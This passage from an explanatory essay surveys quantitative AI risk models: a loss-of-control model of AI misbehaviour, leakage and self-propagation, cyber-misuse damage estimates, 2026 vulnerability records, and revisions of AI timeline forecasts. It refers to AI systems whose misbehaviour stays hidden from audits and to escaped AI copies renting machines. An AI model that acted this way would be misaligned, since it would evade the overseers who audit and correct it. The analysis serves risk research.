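The model has passed one test so far: it predicts that newer audits should find more misbehaviour in the same older AI models, and Anthropic's reports show this. This is weak support, because any improvement in auditing would produce the same result. The model also predicts that observed misbehaviour will start to rise as AI takes over development, which is a more demanding test. Even then, a low observed rate could not prove that the outcome would be safe, because for every sampled run that ended safely, EleutherAI found an unsafe run whose observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of it.

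### SaferAI's models of cyber attacks

Misuse is easier to model than loss of control because modelers can start from past attacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied SaferAI's method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each kind, they multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success to get the expected damage in a year.

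To estimate the chance of success, they divide the attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 objectives that attackers pursue, such as gaining access to a network or stealing data. They assume an attack succeeds only if every necessary step does. Incident data and expert review provide the values for a world without useful AI. Estimators then estimate how each value would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks of a given difficulty on two hacking benchmarks. A computer repeatedly draws a value for each input from the estimators' ranges and combines these values to produce a spread of possible damage.

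The spread is wide because errors in the four quantities multiply. If AI raises each quantity by half, damage rises about fivefold. If each could do anything from staying the same to doubling, the change in damage could be anywhere from no increase to a 16-fold rise.

The AI of 2025 raised the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios, and a model that could solve every benchmark task raised it considerably further. No single factor accounted for most of the increase. AI sometimes helped attackers try more often, and sometimes helped them succeed more often or do more damage.

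Nine cybersecurity experts made the estimates for one scenario. They disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. For the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues used language models to simulate experts, and asked one human expert to look for implausible values. In the scenario estimated by both the experts and the models, the models' probabilities were similar to the experts', but their estimate of total risk was lower. The models' ranges were also narrower, especially for very capable AI, although they were not based on better evidence.

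The results are hard to use for estimating catastrophic risk. The models count only economic damage, and neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, which many attacks require. Expected damage also doesn't show how large individual events are. An expected loss of a billion dollars a year could come from a thousand attacks that each cost a million, or from a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an attack that costs a trillion. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) adds that attackers adapt to new defences, so models built on past data soon go out of date. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

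### What the 2026 records show

Records of software flaws offer a partial check on such models. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that researchers and companies had published about 100,000 flaws in 2026 by 13 November, compared with about 48,000 in all of 2025. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to searches with AI. If attacks rose in proportion to the flaws found, the number of exploited flaws should have doubled too.

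Most counts show a smaller rise:

| Count | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|
| VulnCheck, first half of 2026, compared with the previous half-year | +10% |
| US government list, compared with a year earlier | +37% |
| VulnCheck, 1 January to 13 November 2026, compared with all of 2025 | +54% |
| Google, monthly average for January to August 2026, compared with 2025 | +67% |

The first row comes from *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026). The second comes from an analysis by the security group Cisco Talos, reported in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026). For the third, Cornelißen gives 1,363 exploited flaws, and VulnCheck (2026) counted 884 in 2025. At the same daily pace, the full-year total for 2026 would be about 1,570, or 78 per cent more than in 2025. The last row uses totals from *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000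 per month* (Greig, 2026), which gives 141 in eight months and 127 in all of 2025. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026), which also cites Google, puts the growth in exploitation at almost 100 per cent.

According to VulnCheck, about 1.4 per cent of discovered flaws were exploited both in the first half of 2026 and in November. If that share stayed constant, doubling the number of discovered flaws would double the number exploited. But VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) gives a share of 1.9 per cent for the first half of 2025, so exploitation grew more slowly than discovery over the following year.

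The rate at which flaws are newly exploited may be rising. VulnCheck counted 495 in the first half of the year, and its November total was 868 higher. If both totals use the same definition, the monthly rate more than doubled over those four and a half months. But Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that combines several lists including VulnCheck's, had only 674 for the first eight months. Either exploitation rose sharply in the autumn or the counts are not comparable. Zero Day Clock does not divide exploited flaws by recorded ones, because more organisations can now file records, which raises the total without making software less safe.

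The recent share also looks low because of the delay between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation. The median delay for exploited flaws fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, but many flaws published this autumn are not yet 80 days old.

Talos has a plausible explanation for the slower growth in exploitation. Attackers need only enough working flaws to reach their targets, and they use the same ones against many victims, so finding more helps them little. Flaws found with AI were also no more likely to be exploited than others. Garrity found confirmed attacks on 14 of 1,061 AI-found flaws, or 1.3 per cent.

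These records are evidence against any model in which damage rises in proportion to the number of known flaws. They do not refute the models of Murray and colleagues, which predict damage in dollars, because the lists count a flaw once whether it is used in one attack or ten thousand. Insurance claims and company losses would test those models better, but they would mainly show frequent, moderate losses. Even a decade of good data could leave the probability of a trillion-dollar attack very uncertain.

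### False precision and sensitivity analysis

An estimate of the probability of catastrophe can be more precise than the knowledge behind it. In Charles Jones's model, a society with a risk aversion of 2 should accept a one-time extinction risk of up to 4.9 per cent in return for 10 per cent growth. Carlsmith's original estimate of 5.1 per cent is just above that limit, so it seems the society should reject the gamble. But the estimate would have been 4.9 per cent, and the gamble acceptable, if Carlsmith had given his third premise 38 per cent instead of 40, and nobody can judge such a premise that precisely.

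A wide range can be more honest than a point estimate or no number at all, since leaving numbers out does not remove the uncertainty. In *The 2026 Vulnerability Forecast Update*, Gamblin and Leverett (2026) revised their forecast for the year's recorded flaws to about 66,000. The actual number passed 100,000 five months later. Readers had earlier questioned the width of their prediction intervals, which extended to about 100,000, but the extreme values proved more useful than the central one. Experts' judgements can also be good enough to act on. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out that the US nuclear regulator uses them to estimate the risks of power plants. That precedent is only partly reassuring, since engineers understand how a reactor fails far better than anyone understands how an AI system acquires its goals.

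These models are more useful for sensitivity analysis, which can show which disagreements matter, than for their headline figures. In Carlsmith's chain, further evidence that powerful AI is affordable and profitable can at most double his original estimate, so someone who wants to narrow the range should study the later premises. In EleutherAI's model, the outcome depends mainly on leakage and self-propagation, and hardly at all on the destroyed fraction. For cyber attacks, the experts disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers, which police and security companies could help to measure.

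Varying a model's inputs can mislead if the model's structure is wrong. EleutherAI's main runs hold leakage and self-propagation constant over time, so trying different constant values cannot show the effect of fluctuations. When EleutherAI let both fluctuate, the proportion of runs that stayed below the 10 per cent line fell from 35 per cent to between 20 and 29 per cent, depending on the size and kind of fluctuation. Bad periods could let the uncooperative pool grow too large to bring back under control, and good periods added too little safety to make up for this.

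## How far have forecasts moved when new data came in?

Forecasts of when AI will reach a given ability can be compared with new data every few months, though nobody can yet check a probability of catastrophe against events. Many threat models take their dates from these timing forecasts, so it matters how far the dates have moved and why.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, a 2020 draft for Open Philanthropy, was the first large forecast based on hardware. It estimated when transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution, would arrive. According to Epoch AI's guide to the report, Cotra treated compute as the main bottleneck, which let her replace a vague question about progress with one about floating-point operations (FLOP).

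Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. She had no direct way to know, so she based her estimate on several quantities from biology, which she called anchors. Some assumed a network that computes about as much as a human brain and learns from tasks lasting seconds, hours or years. Another counted all the computation in animal brains over evolution. She gave the anchors 90 per cent of the weight and left 10 per cent for the possibility that they were all too low. She then used spending, chip prices and software progress to project how much compute a developer could afford each year. Her median date for when a developer could afford enough was about 2050.

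In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave transformative AI a 15 per cent chance by 2030, 35 per cent by 2036 and 60 per cent by 2050, with a median of about 2040. Cotra moved the forecast earlier partly because AI had progressed surprisingly fast and training on short tasks looked more likely to be enough. But Cotra had also adopted a less demanding definition of "transformative", so part of the revision reflects that change rather than new information about AI.

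### The input that was wrong

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses a report card by John Crox to compare Cotra's Bio Anchors forecast with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. Her projections of spending and chip prices were close, but she expected software progress of 30 per cent a year, and it was about 200 per cent.

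Suppose that a transformative model needs 10¹² times the effective compute of the best model of 2020, roughly the distance the forecast had to cover. At a constant growth rate:

years = 12 ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth in effective compute)

| Hardware growth | Software growth | Years from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold (forecast) | 1.3-fold (forecast) | 21.6 |
| 3.6-fold (actual) | 1.3-fold (forecast) | 17.9 |
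| 2.8-fold (forecast) | 3-fold (actual) | 13.1 |
| 3.6-fold (actual) | 3-fold (actual) | 11.7 |

Correcting only the hardware figure brings the date forward by less than four years, while correcting only the software figure does so by more than eight. Cotra's own median was later than the date in the top row because she expected growth in spending to slow eventually.

The software estimate came mainly from one study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 model halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two and a half years, reasoning that researchers could optimise directly for such a narrow test. A commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* noted that newer data suggested a halving time of about one year. Even the unadjusted 16-month figure, equivalent to 1.7-fold growth a year, would have greatly underestimated progress. Later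 research found that software progress can look ten times faster on a hard task than on an easy one, where researchers have already found most of the improvements.

Cotra had written that she spent the least time on this input. Critics spent much of their time on the biological comparisons, but according to Astral Codex Ten, keeping only the human-brain anchor with tasks of hours to days would barely have changed the result. The report also gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had warned that the report's range was too narrow because it used single values instead of distributions for software progress and chip prices.

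### AI 2027 and the longer forecasts that followed

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario in which a fictional company automates its programming, then its research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario. The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later because their forecasts had a long tail of late dates. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

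One version of the forecast behind the story extrapolated METR's time horizon. This is the length of software task that an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At 50 per cent reliability, the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

In December 2025 the group replaced its model. With Lifland's median inputs, the old model had predicted a "superhuman coder" in January 2027, and the new one predicted it in December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) divides the five years as follows:

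| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates for the time-horizon trend and related inputs | about 1 year |
| Less help from AI before it fully automates coding | about 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | about 1 year |
| Experiments need compute as well as labour | about 1 year |

Slower measured progress on time horizons accounted for only 0.6 years of the five-year shift, while changes to the model's structure accounted for at least three. The old version ignored diminishing returns, so a lasting doubling of research productivity permanently doubled the rate of software progress. It also had a bug that exaggerated how much early AI systems would help. The group described the shift as three to five years because the gap is only 3.25 years if the old model uses a steady exponential trend for time horizons.

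Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI at the level of top experts moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to the start of 2035, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Newspapers reported that an expert had delayed the end of humanity. The group complained that some articles exaggerated the change by comparing the project's old most likely year with its new median.

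### Back towards earlier dates

The next revision instead moved the forecasts earlier, mostly because of new measurements. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An Automated Coder is an AI that a leading developer would rather keep than its entire human programming staff. METR had improved its test, and new models continued the faster trend seen since 2024. Kokotajlo therefore cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. If the milestone is ten doublings away, it would arrive 15 months sooner under Kokotajlo's new estimate.

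Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at the new doubling rate. This part of the revision was a judgement, because no measurement shows what the required horizon is.

The group also compared events with the scenario itself. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable quantities were moving at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The scenario has AI go from automating all coding to superintelligence between January and December 2027. Counting from its publication in April 2025:

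Start: 21 months ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months, or December 2027  
End: 33 months ÷ 0.65 ≈ 51 months, or mid-2029

Allowing for slower growth in compute and staff moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The 65 per cent figure is an average over categories, and averaging over individual predictions instead gives 75 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion, but the best score on a well-known programming test in mid-2025 was 74.5 per cent, below the scenario's 85. Time horizons were growing 1.04 times as fast as the group's intended curve, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve it had published, which contained an error. By July, newer data had raised the overall figure to about 75 per cent, and in August the group gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent.

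### Extrapolating the uplift

By then the group had lost confidence in time horizons as its only guide. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added the revenue of the leading AI developer and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a developer's programmers. Uplift has a clearer endpoint than time horizon because an Automated Coder should produce a very large uplift, but nobody knows what time horizon it would have.

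The simplest version assumes that the excess over 1, which is the part of the speed that AI adds, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling of the excess every 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder:

months = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1))  
5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 21 months, or May 2028

Changing one input at a time, and counting from mid-August 2026, gives:

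| Uplift today | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 8 months | 20 | June 2029 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |

The finishing threshold affects the forecast date least, although it is the input that nobody can observe yet. Raising it from 20 to 32 delays the date by four months, while doubling times of 3.5 and 8 months give dates 19 months apart.

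The 3.5-month estimate comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose reported coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The excess over 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lengthens this to 3.5 months because the model staff were using at the end, Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. The doubling time is still right if staff always overstate the excess by the same factor, but it is too short if they became more enthusiastic as the models improved. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

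Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him nearly the same date. The agreement is some evidence, but he chose the inputs for all three, and the group admits it may have chosen values that confirmed its existing views. The published forecasts also differed a good deal between people. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland's 80 per cent interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

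### The November revision

Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027 if developers did not deliberately slow down. In August, even Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates of the three, had given a SAR only even odds of arriving before 2029. The group now gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

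The main cause was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which implied that AI was making the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast. In Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive one, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4 per cent. METR's alternative analyses of the benchmarks would give a speed-up of about 1.1 to 2.5 times.

The group then kept only those simulated futures in which AI's speed-up matched the new estimate. In these runs the median date for a SAR was February 2027. Requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 as well made the date later, because the runs that remained had slower growth. Simpler methods gave later dates:

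| What the group extrapolated | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing and interpreting experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Uplift gained per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Uplift reported by staff | mid-2028 |

Most of these methods use data from Anthropic, so an error in that data could affect several of them at once.

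Filtering the simulations changes the model's inputs but keeps its structure. This is a weakness, because an event that had only a 4 per cent chance under the model should also reduce confidence in the model itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone was 80 per cent confident in the model, and that the event had a 30 per cent chance under the alternatives. Their confidence in the model should fall to about 35 per cent. The group looked for reasons why the model had been wrong and reached no strong conclusion.

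The group calculates that a research speed-up of 1.7 puts reality five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August, the speed-up had been much further behind the scenario than the other quantities the group tracked. The change may reflect real acceleration, but the speed-up is probably also poorly measured, since it went from far behind the scenario to well ahead of it in three months.

### Revisions from data and revisions from structure

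A forecast can change because events were unexpected or because the forecaster found a fault in the model. Rerunning the old model with new data separates these two causes. Crox did this with Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which extended Cotra's by letting AI speed up its own development. According to Astral Codex Ten, that extension moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043, and Epoch AI's newer growth rates then moved it to 2030.

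| Revision | Direction | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's extension, 2023 | 10 years earlier | Structure |
| Crox's rerun, 2025 | 13 years earlier | Data |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | 3 to 5 years later | Mostly structure |
| April 2026 | about 1.5 years earlier | Mostly data |
| August 2026 | slightly earlier | New methods and data |
| November 2026 | a year or more earlier | Data from one company |

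Structural errors are harder to allow for than errors in a model's inputs. Varying the inputs of the April 2025 model could not have revealed that it lacked diminishing returns. Lifland had placed his own median about a year later than the model's to allow for unknown mistakes, and by December 2025 he thought this had been right. In August 2026 he again placed his median later than the model's, but by less, because he trusted the new model more. Three months later the evidence pointed to a much earlier date than the model's. This may mean that forecasters should allow for unknown errors by widening a forecast in both directions.

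### If compute grows more slowly

All the AI Futures Project's forecasts since August assume that developers go as fast as they technically can. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what happens if they cannot keep adding compute at the old rate. In their model, time horizon depends on effective compute, and software improves only through experiments that use compute. Since time horizons and OpenAI's R&D compute have both grown at steady exponential rates, it follows that:

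future growth of time horizon = past growth of time horizon × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

Growth rates here are measured on a logarithmic scale. If growth in a developer's compute slowed from fourfold to 2.5-fold a year, a time horizon that had been doubling every four months would double every six.

A slowdown in compute growth delays distant milestones most. If time horizons double every seven months at first, but compute growth halves after 28 months and each doubling then takes 14 months, a milestone five doublings away arrives after 42 months instead of 35. One that is ten doublings away arrives after 112 months instead of 70, because more of its doublings fall in the slow period.

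Whitfill and colleagues applied the formula to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth in compute slows from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For AI that completes them 80 per cent of the time, the delay would be seven years.

To test the assumption behind the formula, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the training method stays the same. On a logarithmic scale, time horizon rose with training compute in a nearly straight line, though it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. If the levelling-off is real, the delays would be longer, with a one-week time horizon coming seven years late instead of two. They do not consider evidence from two families decisive.

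The model assumes that no amount of labour can speed up research, which rules out a software intelligence explosion. Even with human researchers added to the model, halving the growth of compute still cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45 per cent, instead of 50. But AI researchers could multiply much faster than human staff. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, METR expected limits on compute to slow the trend somewhat, and the automation of research to speed it up once time horizons reached tens of hours.

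If AI can do most AI research by the end of 2027, a slowdown in compute that begins in 2028 comes too late to prevent it, though it could still limit what follows. If AI falls slightly short, the remaining progress has to happen during the slowdown and could take years longer. This sensitivity is one reason a forecast like Lifland's has such a long tail.

### Doubts about 2027

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's progress has accelerated but objects that METR's evidence covers only AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take longer often think that an AI could become excellent at AI research and still lack data from other fields, or struggle with work that is hard to grade. METR's assessment doesn't test this. The objection is stronger against the forecast for AI that surpasses experts at virtually everything than against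 the one for a SAR.

Tadepalli also doubts the large uplifts that Anthropic's staff report. With Greenblatt's exponents, making every researcher 7 times as fast is equivalent to multiplying experiment compute by 7^(0.55/0.45), or about 11. Anthropic should then be willing to give up 91 per cent of its experiment compute to keep its AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was to give up 30 per cent of their team's compute to keep the newest models, which implies an uplift of only about 1.3.

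OpenAI's question is good because it makes people put a number on how much they value the AI. But the alternative it offered was an older model, GPT-5.2, so the answer excludes whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. An uplift of 1.3 therefore underestimates AI's whole effect, though it still makes a figure of 7 or 12 harder to believe.

Tadepalli also cites Google DeepMind's recent return to the frontier as evidence that better internal models don't give their owners a decisive advantage in research. If they did, a company with weaker ones should have fallen further behind. Tadepalli allows that the gap between unreleased models may still be large.

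In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks that much of the November revision was overdue, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration for months, and that some people are now overreacting. Unlike Tadepalli, he expects a SAR to lead quickly to generally superhuman AI.

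### What an earlier date changes in a threat model

An earlier date leaves less time for safeguards, and the loss can be more than proportional. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models the period between an Automated Coder and AI that outperforms top experts. In its scenario, a developer's compute quadruples every year and 5 per cent of it goes to safety research. An 18-month period gives safety research about 3.8 times as much total compute as a 9-month period, because most of the compute comes near the end. Capability also rises fastest at the end, so researchers have the least time with the models that most need study.

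Safeguards that take a fixed time to build may not be ready if a model arrives sooner. A secure data centre that takes two years to complete could protect a model that arrives in 2029, but not one that arrives in 2027. Lifland and colleagues expect that if a company trained a SAR soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. They call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

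An earlier date also means less hardware at the critical moment. If the world's AI compute grows 2.5-fold a year, there will be about one-sixteenth as much at the end of 2027 as at the end of 2030. If the chips in 2030 could run 100 million copies of a model, those in 2027 could run about 6 million. Fewer copies would be available for research and defense, and escaped copies would have fewer machines to rent.

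It is less clear whether AI would then improve more slowly. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kokotajlo suggests that a later start could make subsequent progress extremely fast, because developers would have accumulated vast amounts of compute and the first methods to succeed might use it inefficiently, leaving much to improve. In the same work's simulations, however, faster progress was more common after an early start. A feedback loop at least as strong as the one in AI 2027 occurred in 17 per cent of all runs, but in 35 per cent of those that reached a superhuman coder in 2027, since the conditions that make AI good at research early also tend to make it improve quickly afterwards. A threat model with an early date should therefore assume less hardware, but not slower progress afterwards.
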